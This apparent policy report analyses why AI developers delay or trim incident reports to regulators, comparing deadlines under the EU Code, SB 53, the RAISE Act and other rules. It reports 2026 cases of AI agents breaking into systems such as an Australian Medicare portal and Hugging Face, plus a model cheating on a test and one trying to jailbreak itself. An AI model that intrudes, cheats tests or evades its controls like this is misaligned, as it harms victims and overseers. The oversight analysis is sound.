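A developer may wait to report a fact even if it fully intends to be honest, because it can report the fact later but cannot take a report back. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) studied managers who receive several pieces of news over time. When deciding whether to disclose one piece, a manager must also consider what he may learn and disclose later.

Suppose reporting an incident today would cost a developer 20 million. Four more weeks of investigation have a 25% chance of showing that the incident was minor, which would cut the cost to 4 million. Waiting therefore reduces the expected cost of the report to 16 million. If there is a 5% chance that someone else exposes the incident in the meantime, which would cost the developer 80 million, the expected cost of waiting rises to 19.2 million, still slightly less than reporting at once. If the chance of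 exposure is 10%, the expected cost of waiting is 22.4 million, and the developer would do better to report immediately.

Officials should expect the longest delays when no outsider has noticed the incident and the facts are still unclear. An upcoming product launch or funding round can give the developer more reason to wait, since bad news may do less damage afterward. When a developer says it needed time to investigate, an official can ask what it learned in that time. If the final notice contains nothing the company did not know in the first week, the investigation does not explain the delay.

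### Framing through tests, thresholds and comparisons

Milgrom also modelled a buyer who can take in only some of the available evidence. The seller shows the most favourable items, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If a developer runs 40 safety tests and describes only the best five, an official who knows about all 40 will not be fooled, but one who thinks there were only five will be. Milgrom left aside the case in which the receiver does not know how much evidence exists, which is the normal situation for someone reading a safety report. The official should therefore ask how many tests the developer ran, including those it abandoned.

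Test conditions can change a result just as much. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Both figures are correct, but a developer that reports only the first shows the risk from a casual user and leaves out the higher risk from a determined attacker.

Thresholds can create loopholes. Suppose a rule requires a score of at least 70 on each of two tests. One model scores 60 and 90, another scores 90 and 60, and both fail. A service that sends each request to one of the two at random would average 75 on each test and pass, although neither model has improved. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a mixture of failing models can pass, no set of incentives can keep out every non-compliant provider and retain every compliant one. Checklists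 of separate requirements typically have this flaw. An official who receives an average should ask for the results of each model behind it.

A developer can make a weak result look good by comparing it with a weak enough rival or an old enough model. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may cite competitors with worse governance to argue that their own needs no improvement.

Framing is attractive because it spares the developer much of the damage from disclosure at little risk. In the rule, both p and q are low, because each sentence is true and intent to mislead is hard to prove. Developers can also write sentences that are too general to be wrong. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed documentation for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that safety sections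 often include a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing the tests or the failures.

### What pushes developers towards candour

Companies that expect to deal with an authority for years have more to lose from deception. Grossman left repeated dealings out of his model because he wanted the strongest case for withholding information. Suppose an authority discovers a concealment and then examines the developer's next ten reports so closely that each costs the developer an extra 3 million. R rises from 30 to 60 million, and the expected loss from concealment in the starting case rises from 16 to 22 million, so the developer reports. An authority can strengthen this effect by keeping a record of each company's past claims and checking reports more closely after a misleading one. The effect will be weaker in a country where the developer has little business.

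A hidden incident is more likely to be discovered when more staff know about it. If 20 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. Facts known to a whole engineering team are therefore riskier to hide than facts known to two executives, and whistleblower protections increase the risk further.

Data on open-weight models show little sign that customers reward openness. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and counted safety-related terms in their documentation. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how thorough the documentation was. The developer's identity mattered more. Keyword counts are a crude measure, and people who download free models may care less about safety documents than a bank or a ministry buying a service. Still, an official should not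 assume that demand from users will produce better reports.

Disclosures by rivals put pressure on companies that stay silent. When one developer publishes the number of runs it searched and the incidents it found, its competitors can no longer credibly claim that such a search is impossible. Disclosure may also hurt them less, because theirs will not be the only embarrassing record. Charnock and colleagues think companies may improve their practices to look "best in class".

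Charnock and colleagues argue in the same paper that developers face "only weak incentives to mislead" in their reports about internal models, because California's SB 53 requires companies to publish a framework for managing risks from internal use. They reason that regulators and others can use this written record against companies whose safety claims later prove incomplete, inaccurate or misleading. They also acknowledge that outsiders may find developers' reports hard to verify and that a developer could understate its risks.

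A written record mainly raises q and R in the rule. It makes a misleading claim easier to prove and more embarrassing once someone has found contrary evidence, but it does little to help anyone find that evidence. If the chance of discovery in the invented case were 10%, the developer would expect to lose only 13 million by concealing, even if the authority were certain to collect the fine, so it would still conceal a fact that cost 20 million to disclose. The argument is most convincing for specific claims that victims, staff or outside evaluators can check. It is much weaker for omissions about internal use, because the record contains only what the developer chose to include.

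## Why foreign authorities are told less than home regulators

A developer risks less by withholding a fact from a foreign authority than from one at home, because the foreign authority may struggle to collect a fine and most of the staff who know the facts live in another country. Developers would therefore be expected to tell foreign authorities less, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Australia learned of the Medicare break-in at least 29 days after OpenAI discovered it. However, The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that an EU official said in July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew.

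### What OpenAI gives to different authorities

OpenAI is a useful test case because it deals with authorities of several kinds.

| Authority | What OpenAI must report | What it has provided | Can outsiders read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US federal testing centre | No clear duty to report agents' break-ins | Safeguards for testing, by agreement | Only what the two sides publish |
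| California's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents"; quarterly summaries on internal use | Unknown | No |
| EU AI Office | Serious incidents; Model Reports, as a signatory of the Code | A notice about Hugging Face; answers to questions | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Safeguards for testing, by agreement | Only what the two sides publish |
| Australian Government | Nothing in 2026 | The September email, then an apology and testimony | Largely |

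On paper, the AI Office can expect more reports from developers than the US federal government can. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report break-ins by their agents. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it defines these incidents so narrowly that no agent's escape has clearly qualified. California may therefore have received nothing about the best-known incidents through its mandatory channel, even though it is a home regulator. Starting in 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, but they will use essentially the same definition.

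The US government may come to be told more. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI is working on a way to report incidents to it. In June 2026, OpenAI also proposed writing the state reporting laws into federal law, overriding the states and strengthening CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Neither plan offers foreign governments a similar channel.

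Developers' public documents hardly differ between home and abroad. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the safety framework that California requires and the public summary that the EU Code requires. Any unequal treatment must therefore be in the non-public reports, most of which outsiders cannot compare. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and its emergency office must publish annual summaries from 2027 that contain only anonymised, aggregated information. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect confidential information.

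Outsiders can closely examine only the Australian incident notice, because Australia's government released the emails. A government has publicly condemned that notice. The notices to Brussels may have contained just as little detail, so the Australian email alone does not show that OpenAI treated Australia worse than anyone else.

### Weaker legal reach

If weak legal reach is the cause, disclosure should depend on each jurisdiction's law rather than on whether it is foreign. California and the EU would then receive similar reports, and jurisdictions without a reporting law would receive the least.

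The procedure in OpenAI's framework would produce this pattern. Staff check whether applicable law requires them to report an incident and, if so, report it by the deadline. They also consider whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable", including under voluntary commitments. Australia had no reporting law, so it depended on staff judging that outreach was advisable.

A vague law gives the developer a similar choice. In September, independent researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI about the incident but had received no formal incident report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried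 to exploit security flaws. Euractiv suggested that the company might be interpreting the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly.

American authorities also have powers over companies that don't come from reporting laws. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that state attorneys general secured safety commitments from OpenAI when it restructured. The attorneys general can ask whether OpenAI has kept those commitments, while foreign governments have no comparable power over its corporate structure.

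### Trade secrets and lawsuits

A developer worried about its trade secrets is likely to report an incident promptly but leave out technical details. It is likely to be most guarded with governments that have local AI companies to support. Charnock and colleagues describe a plausible version of this worry, in which details of how a company uses its internal models could reveal where it uses them in the training process, or show competitors an entirely new use for such models.

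Fear of local rivals explains little about the Medicare email, because saying that the model had retrieved credentials belonging to Services Australia would have revealed nothing about OpenAI's methods. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the UK institute non-public versions of their filters, even though Google DeepMind, a major competitor, has its headquarters in London. The companies may have trusted the institute to keep their secrets, which would make confidentiality more important than the presence of a rival.

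Fear of lawsuits is likely to affect some parts of a report more than others. A cautious lawyer would leave in the date and the victim but remove anything about fault, earlier warnings or the root cause. The EU Code tries to reduce this fear by stating that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing" (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). However, that statement cannot stop a victim from using the facts in a report as evidence.

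The risk of litigation is a weak explanation for why developers tell foreign authorities less than home regulators, because American companies also face lawsuits at home. It could still matter in a country that is likely to publish what it receives. Australia's release of the Medicare emails helped the public understand the incident, but it may also make developers more careful about what they write to the Australian government.

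### Security limits and political backing

National security limits should apply to particular material, such as a powerful model or a method of attack, and should not prevent a developer from telling a government that an AI agent entered the government's systems.

In the clearest case, the home government as well as the developer delayed a foreign authority's access. The case concerns Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic gave a restricted group of companies access to it in April 2026. The EU needed American approval to get access, and the US government at first opposed giving the model to governments outside the United States because it wanted to preserve the American lead in AI, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*, which relays CNBC. Anthropic's chief executive,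 Dario Amodei, had said he was interested in making Mythos available to allies.

The EU's own concerns also caused some of the delay. By late July, Anthropic had agreed to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, analyse Mythos. The Commission was still negotiating how to test it without endangering essential infrastructure or letting the company obtain sensitive information, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. By 10 September, ENISA was testing a newer version, Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

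Secrecy may create a longer-lasting gap in what foreign authorities are told about nuclear risk. According to OpenAI's framework, developers cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and the company will work with national-security bodies on how to assess the danger. A foreign authority may never see the results of that work, even if the company is willing to share them.

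Apart from any security limits, a developer that expects political backing from Washington might openly refuse a foreign request, and its reports to foreign authorities will probably get worse during trade disputes. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum saying that his administration would consider tariffs in response to foreign fines, taxes and rules that burden American technology companies. That threat could make a foreign regulator hesitate to fine a developer, which would reduce what the developer expects to lose by concealing information.

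Developers with the same home government have nevertheless responded to the EU in different ways. The Commission's list of signatories to the Code, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

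Political backing alone cannot explain this split. xAI does not seem to have objected mainly to safety reporting, since it signed the chapter that requires Model Reports and detailed incident notices. Meta may show its compliance with the Act in another way, so an official comparing its documents with OpenAI's should allow for the different format before treating a missing item as concealment.

### No known contact

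A developer that does not know whom to tell would probably send a full report, but late or to the wrong place. This problem should disappear once the foreign government names a contact.

OpenAI sent its email to Services Australia to a poor address even though the company knew people in the government. An email released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) shows that, before announcing its Australian office, OpenAI had sent an official at the department a confidential briefing and offered to direct journalists to the minister. In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) launched a national programme with Australian partners. It also had a head of public policy in Sydney, whose appointment IT Brief Australia's *OpenAI hires Brent Thomas to lead public policy in ANZ* (2026) reported in March. The security staff who wrote the email to Services Australia may not have consulted these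 colleagues, but someone in the company could have found the right official with a telephone call.

Canada offers a partly similar case. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that OpenAI promised to set up a point of contact for Canadian police after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's first ChatGPT account in 2025 without alerting police. It said it would have alerted them under its new rules, which suggests that its threshold for reporting mattered more than the lack of a contact. The case also concerned a user's conduct rather than a fault in a model.

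### Reports the EU may not have been owed

OpenAI's notice to the European Commission about the Hugging Face attack is evidence against the theory that foreign authorities are told less. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required the notice. Fischer and Presta say that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the attack, because it caused no death, injury, serious property damage, disruption of critical infrastructure or breach of fundamental rights. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI notified the Commission before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August.

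OpenAI also notified the Commission quickly. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably involved, and the Commission confirmed on 23 July that it had received a notification. That is at most three days, compared with at least 29 for Australia. But Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it quiet, whereas nobody in Australia had noticed the Medicare intrusion. The difference in speed may therefore reflect the risk of exposure more than OpenAI's opinion of the two governments.

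A second report to the EU, about the dormant German wiki, would be stronger evidence if it came from OpenAI. Outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents on the wiki. CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* relayed a Reuters story of 7 September that the Commission had received a report on the takeover. Hennis argued that OpenAI may not have been required to file one, because the takeover did not clearly meet the Act's definition of a serious incident.

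Eleven days later, however, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. As quoted in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), the spokesman said that the Commission knew about the incident and had received an incident report from OpenAI, but he did not say that the report was about the wiki. He could have meant the Hugging Face notice. Until the Commission clarifies this, officials should not treat the wiki report as proof that developers tell the EU more than they must.

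Audiences at home also learn of incidents late. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google waited nearly two months to tell the public. Fischer and Presta note that it did so only because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

### Whether expertise gets more than legal power

The UK institute cannot compel American companies to hand over their models, but it evaluated Mythos before the April launch. At the start of June, the British government was the only body outside the United States known to have had access, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, citing the Financial Times. The EU, which had a law and would soon be able to enforce it, was still discussing terms of access.

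The UK institute's expertise probably helped it get early access, because skilled testers find weaknesses that a developer can fix before criminals find them. A developer also takes less risk by showing a fault to an institute that cannot fine it than to a regulator that can. But the UK is also a close security ally of the United States, and its institute began working with developers years before the EU AI Office had enforcement powers. Any of these factors could explain the early access.

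In May, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a new model on its own initiative, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no concrete talks about access, according to tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*. The Commission had the same expertise and legal powers in both cases, so they don't explain the difference. The companies may have had different attitudes, or the US government may have objected more strongly to sharing Anthropic's Mythos model.

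A developer can give an institute access to test its latest filters and still not disclose that an agent escaped the month before. The developer also chooses which models and safeguards to offer for testing. A legal duty is more useful for obtaining facts that a developer would rather hide, while a good working relationship can produce technical detail that the law did not anticipate. For an authority with neither, building a small team that developers find useful may be quicker than passing a law, but the authority should still ask developers for a written commitment to report incidents.

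### Passing reports between governments

Confidentiality rules limit how much of the missing information a foreign authority can get from a home regulator. California's SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. The office must weigh risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before it shares a report.

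Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have an agreement that protects it adequately. A foreign authority that wants reports this way should negotiate the agreement before an incident, because negotiations could take far longer than the response to a break-in allows. The developer can also consent to sharing. The authority can ask it for dated copies of every notice it has sent to other authorities about the same event. If the developer refuses, it can still say which authorities it notified and when.

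### How to test the claim

A fair test would compare reports of the same event. Suppose a developer's agent breaks into companies in the United States, France and Australia, and the developer writes to an authority in each country. Researchers would record how many hours after discovery it sent each notice. They would also score each notice on seven of the items the EU Code requires: timeline, harm, affected parties, chain of events, the model's role, corrective actions and root cause. Each item could get 0 points if it is missing, 1 if it is vague and 2 if it contains facts an outsider could check.

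The pattern of scores would help separate the causes. If California and the AI Office both got 12 points on day three and Australia got 6 on day thirty, Australia's weak legal reach would be a likely explanation. A prompt foreign notice that lost points only on technical details would suggest concern about secrets or security. If it lost points on the root cause instead, the company's lawyers would more likely be the reason. A complete report that arrived late at the wrong address would suggest that the company had no contact at the foreign authority.

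The scorers should not know which authority received which notice. They should also separate what the developer volunteered from what it supplied when asked, since a regulator that asks more will usually learn more. They would need several events, because one late notice could be due to one careless employee.

Comparing developers from different countries would provide a further check. If being foreign matters in itself, the French company Mistral would probably tell the AI Office more than it tells the US government, while American companies would tell the US government more. If the law matters more, Mistral and the American companies would probably all tell the AI Office more.

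No authority can make this comparison alone, because each sees mainly the reports sent to it. Authorities could all use the same scoring sheet and share only the scores and dates, which would reveal far less than the reports themselves.

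## Setting a deadline, and how long firms take to report under one

Australia had no deadline for AI incident reports in September 2026, so the government could call OpenAI's email late but could not name a date the company had missed. Piper Alderman notes that the parliamentary committee called for clear reporting deadlines in its final report. With a deadline, an official can show that a report is late by comparing two dates, without having to prove why the developer waited. How strict a deadline is also depends on when the clock starts, so a three-day limit can be looser than a fifteen-day limit that starts earlier.

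### What starts the clock

A reporting deadline can be counted from when an incident happens, when the company suspects it, when the company confirms it, or when the company decides it is serious enough to report.

A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 described the reporting deadline as 15 days "of the incident", but the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, counts the 15 days from discovery. Under the Assembly's version, the deadline for reporting the Medicare break-in would have been 3 July, almost six weeks before the first known sign that OpenAI was aware of it. A deadline that runs from the incident gives companies a reason to monitor well. But a company that finds an old incident has already missed the deadline, so it has a reason to keep quiet.

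The EU Code's reporting period starts earlier than under most rules that depend on what a firm knows. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must report within a set number of days of becoming aware of its model's involvement, even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, so the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches would have ended on 25 July, and OpenAI notified the Commission within that limit.

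New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or when they learn facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that one has (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The second trigger stops a company from postponing its deadline by never writing down a conclusion. However, the text does not specify which trigger counts when they fall on different days, so a developer's lawyer could argue for the later one.

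The reporting period starts latest under the US securities rule, in force since December 2023. A listed company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay", but it still controls when the four days begin.

Two early filings show how much reporting times can vary when a four-day deadline starts only once a company concludes that an incident is material. Microsoft detected an intrusion into its email by a Russian state group on 12 January 2024 and filed a disclosure seven days later. Hewlett Packard Enterprise learned of a similar intrusion, which it attributed to the same group, on 12 December 2023 and filed 43 days later. Neither company had concluded that its incident was material, so the deadline had arguably not started for either.

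A rule also has to specify whose knowledge starts the reporting period. In 2020 the Irish data protection regulator fined Twitter €450,000, partly for reporting a breach late. Twitter's Irish subsidiary, which had the legal duty to report, said it had learned of the breach on 7 January 2019 and reported it the next day. But staff at the American parent had known earlier and had failed to bring in the subsidiary's data protection officer. The regulator decided that the subsidiary should have known by 3 January at the latest. Foreign authorities will face the same problem with AI developers, whose local offices may learn of an incident after headquarters does.

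OpenAI uses its own models to help review about 50 petabytes of data for misaligned behaviour, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If a model flags a run and an employee first reads the flag three weeks later, the company could claim that it became aware only then. An authority can prevent this delay by starting the reporting period a fixed time, such as two days, after any automated alert, whether or not anyone has read it.

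US health privacy rules offer a broader solution by treating a breach as discovered on the first day an organisation knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. This also weakens the incentive not to look for breaches, because a company cannot delay its deadline by ignoring obvious signs. But an official would have to prove that the company should have noticed the breach sooner, which is difficult without access to its logs.

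### Current deadlines

| Rule | Clock starts | Time allowed | First notice and updates | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | Awareness of the model's involvement, including reasonable suspicion | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | May have gaps; updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
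| California's SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Short statement; later amendment optional | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority for 24-hour notices |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Short statement; later amendment optional | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable public authority for 24-hour notices |
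| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours where feasible | May arrive in phases | Data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk to them is high |
| US securities rule | Decision that a cyber incident is material | Four business days | May have gaps; the company must amend it later | The public, through a securities filing |

The Code's graded deadlines bind only companies that have signed its safety chapter, which Meta has not. The AI Act itself requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadline. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not set one for these models either, since it covers only high-risk AI systems, as Freshfields explains.

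The GDPR's limit may soon be longer. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a 96-hour limit and a higher threshold for reporting. The present rule exempts breaches unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Under that position, companies would have to report only breaches likely to cause a *high* risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The change is not yet law. Europe's data protection authorities support the proposals on breach notification, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

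Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), expects the extra day to make "very little difference for most companies", because a first report will be high-level either way and the detail follows later. The same reasoning supports a short limit for AI incidents, provided the authority does not expect a finished investigation. The EU Code handles this well by requiring a signatory that lacks a required fact to record that it is missing, so the reader can tell which facts the signatory lacked and which it left out. California and New York allow but do not require developers to amend their reports, so a developer that finds its first notice was wrong could leave it uncorrected.

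None of the five rules would clearly have required OpenAI to write to Services Australia. Most require a report to a regulator, which may not know the victim or may be in another country. An authority writing a new rule should therefore require two notices, one to the organisation whose system the agent entered and one to a national contact point. Under the Council's position, each EU member state would set up its own entry point for reports under several laws, with an EU-level information point to support them. New York's act may also help foreign authorities a little, because it lets the state office pass reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. California's law lists only American recipients.

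### Delays under breach notification laws

Companies have reported data breaches under legal duties for two decades, but the resulting figures are of limited use. The Australian National Audit Office cites 1,113 reported breaches in Australia in 2024, up from 893 in 2023. The 25% rise could come from more attacks, better detection or more honest reporting, and the count doesn't measure how long companies took to report.

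Estimates of how long intruders go unnoticed vary widely. The security company Mandiant found a median of 11 days in the attacks it investigated in 2024, and 26 days where an outsider alerted the victim. IBM's survey of 604 breached organisations, published the same year, put the average at 194 days. A few breaches that stay hidden for years can raise an average greatly while barely moving a median. Mandiant's cases also include many ransomware attacks, in which the criminals reveal themselves by demanding money. AI agents that stray into a system make no such demand, so 11 days is a poor guide to how quickly anyone would notice them. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the Medicare break-in. Neither estimate covers the time between discovering a breach and reporting it, which is the period a deadline controls.

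For that stage, regulators' decisions give exact dates, though only for companies they caught.

| Company | Knew, or should have known | Told the regulator | Delay | Limit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com (Netherlands) | 13 January 2019 | 7 February 2019 | 25 days | 72 hours | €475,000 |
| Twitter (Ireland) | 3 January 2019 | 8 January 2019 | 5 days | 72 hours | €450,000, partly for poor records |
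| Presence Health (United States) | 22 October 2013 | 31 January 2014 | 101 days | 60 days | $475,000 settlement |

These three cases show that a large company can miss a 72-hour limit by three weeks, and that regulators have punished lateness without first proving that anyone lied, but they cannot show how often companies report late. The penalties would be small for a frontier developer. OpenAI said in autumn 2026 that it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing past agent activity, so each penalty would have covered about one day of that review. According to IRMI, failing to report an incident under the RAISE Act can bring a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

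Companies may also treat the limit as a target. If they investigate for as long as they are allowed, their notices will bunch just before the deadline. An authority with a few dozen reports can check for this by plotting the days from discovery to notice. A cluster on days 13 to 15 of a 15-day limit would suggest that many companies could report sooner, though it would not prove bad faith, since lawyers often hold a draft until it is due.

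Breaches that companies never report are missing from all these figures, and they may be the worst ones. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that listed companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later exposed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of discovery for disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% for withheld ones. The paper concluded that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks, though part of the larger fall may be investors' reaction to the concealment. Still, a regulator that receives prompt notices of mostly minor incidents should not assume that companies report serious ones as quickly, or at all.

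### AI developers' delays in 2026

| Incident | Happened | Developer discovered it | Authority or victim told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 9 July | 20 July | European Commission by 23 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | May | Unknown | No formal report to the AI Office when the case became public | September, by outside researchers |
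| OpenAI: file uploaded to cheat on a test | October 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | 16 September |
| OpenAI: agents shared work files online | April | Unknown | Unknown | 16 September |
| OpenAI: model tried to jailbreak itself | August | August | Unknown | 16 September |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Late July | European Commission, before the public | 30 July |
| Google: three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | Nearly two months later, after a newspaper's enquiry |
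| Meta: misaligned behaviour | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Months after the fact |

Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* gives the starting date for Hugging Face. The Indian Express gives the months for the three cases that OpenAI published on 16 September, but says only that Meta's disclosure came months late. The Insider gives the month of Google's incident. "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) gives the date of Anthropic's disclosure and traces the tests back to April.

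The discovery date is unknown for five of the nine incidents, so an official cannot tell whether the company was slow to notice them or slow to report them. For example, the public learned of OpenAI's October 2025 upload about eleven months after it happened. The company may have found it in an August review and published within weeks, or staff may have noticed it at the time and not disclosed it for most of a year. An authority should therefore require every notice to include the discovery date and the record supporting it. The EU Code makes this practical because signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

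Anthropic's record looks better if the delay is measured from when it discovered an incident rather than from when the incident occurred. The public learned of its earliest incident about three months after it happened, but the company began searching only after OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack was known. If that search uncovered the incident, Anthropic disclosed it within ten days of discovery. That would meet a 15-day deadline, and possibly a five-day deadline for reporting to the Commission, which was told before the public.

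The table can't be used to rank companies. Most of its entries involve OpenAI, partly because OpenAI has published more cases than the others, and a developer that had hidden all its cases would not appear.

### The Australian dates under each rule

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. The next table shows whether that email would have met each time limit, had it applied. Dates are in Australian time, and the business-day count excludes the American holiday on 7 September.

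| Limit | Deadline if the clock started on 12 August | Email of 10 September | On time only if the clock started on or after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (RAISE Act, GDPR) | 15 August | 26 days late | 7 September |
| 5 days (EU Code, cybersecurity breach) | 17 August | 24 days late | 5 September |
| Four business days (US securities rule) | 18 August | 23 days late | 3 September |
| 15 days (SB 53) | 27 August | 14 days late | 26 August |
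| 30 days to assess a suspicion (Australian privacy law) | 11 September | On time | 11 August |

The email misses every AI-specific limit by at least two weeks if the time is counted from when OpenAI became aware of the incident. OpenAI could have argued that the count should start later, because it attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". If it had formally determined on 8 September that an incident had occurred, the email would have met even a 72-hour limit counted from that finding. New York's "reasonable belief" trigger would make this argument harder, since an entry in the security team's records is good evidence that someone believed in August that an incident had occurred.

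The last row points to a risk for Australia's bill. Australia's existing privacy law gives organisations up to 30 days to assess whether they must report a suspected personal data breach. They must assess it quickly, and if they conclude that they must report it, they must do so as soon as practicable. If the new law allowed the same time for AI incidents, OpenAI could claim that it used its 29 days lawfully, and the case that prompted the law might not violate it.

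Definitions could also keep the clock from starting at all. Under the RAISE Act, a critical safety incident must fit one of four descriptions:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this causes death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
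- a model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

An agent that reads internal files on a statistics portal meets none of the first three. The fourth covers deceiving the developer, not an outside website. New York's 72-hour deadline would therefore probably never have started, and a longer deadline with a broader definition would have helped Australia more.

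If a deadline had applied, the flaw could have been closed much sooner. Services Australia took the portal offline at 6 p.m. on 15 September, five days after the email and within hours of confirming the flaw, according to Information Age. If notice had come on 15 August and been handled just as slowly, the portal would have gone offline around 20 August, 26 days earlier. No attacker is known to have used the flaw in those weeks, but OpenAI could not have known that none would.

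### What short deadlines cost

Early reports will contain mistakes, but so do late ones, such as OpenAI's first email, in which the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. The useful part of that email was its description of how the model had made the server carry out instructions without a password. OpenAI had probably worked that out well before September, and it was enough for the agency's staff to start looking for the flaw. An authority can limit the damage from errors by asking developers to mark each statement in a first notice as confirmed, suspected or not yet checked, and by requiring them to correct a statement within a few days of learning it was wrong.

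Lawyers may strip a rushed notice of anything that could be used against the company. To address this, the Australian committee proposes extending "limited use" protection. Regulators could not base penalties on information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. The protection would make candid early notices safer for developers. It should not excuse late reporting, or a company could ignore the deadline and still be protected once it reported.

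Trivial notices are a more serious problem, because they can bury important ones. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, as saying that the inbox that received OpenAI's email to Australia also attracted hoaxes. There was a milder version of this problem under the US securities rule. In May 2024 a senior official at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked companies to stop disclosing incidents they had not found material in the section meant for material ones, because investors might confuse the two.

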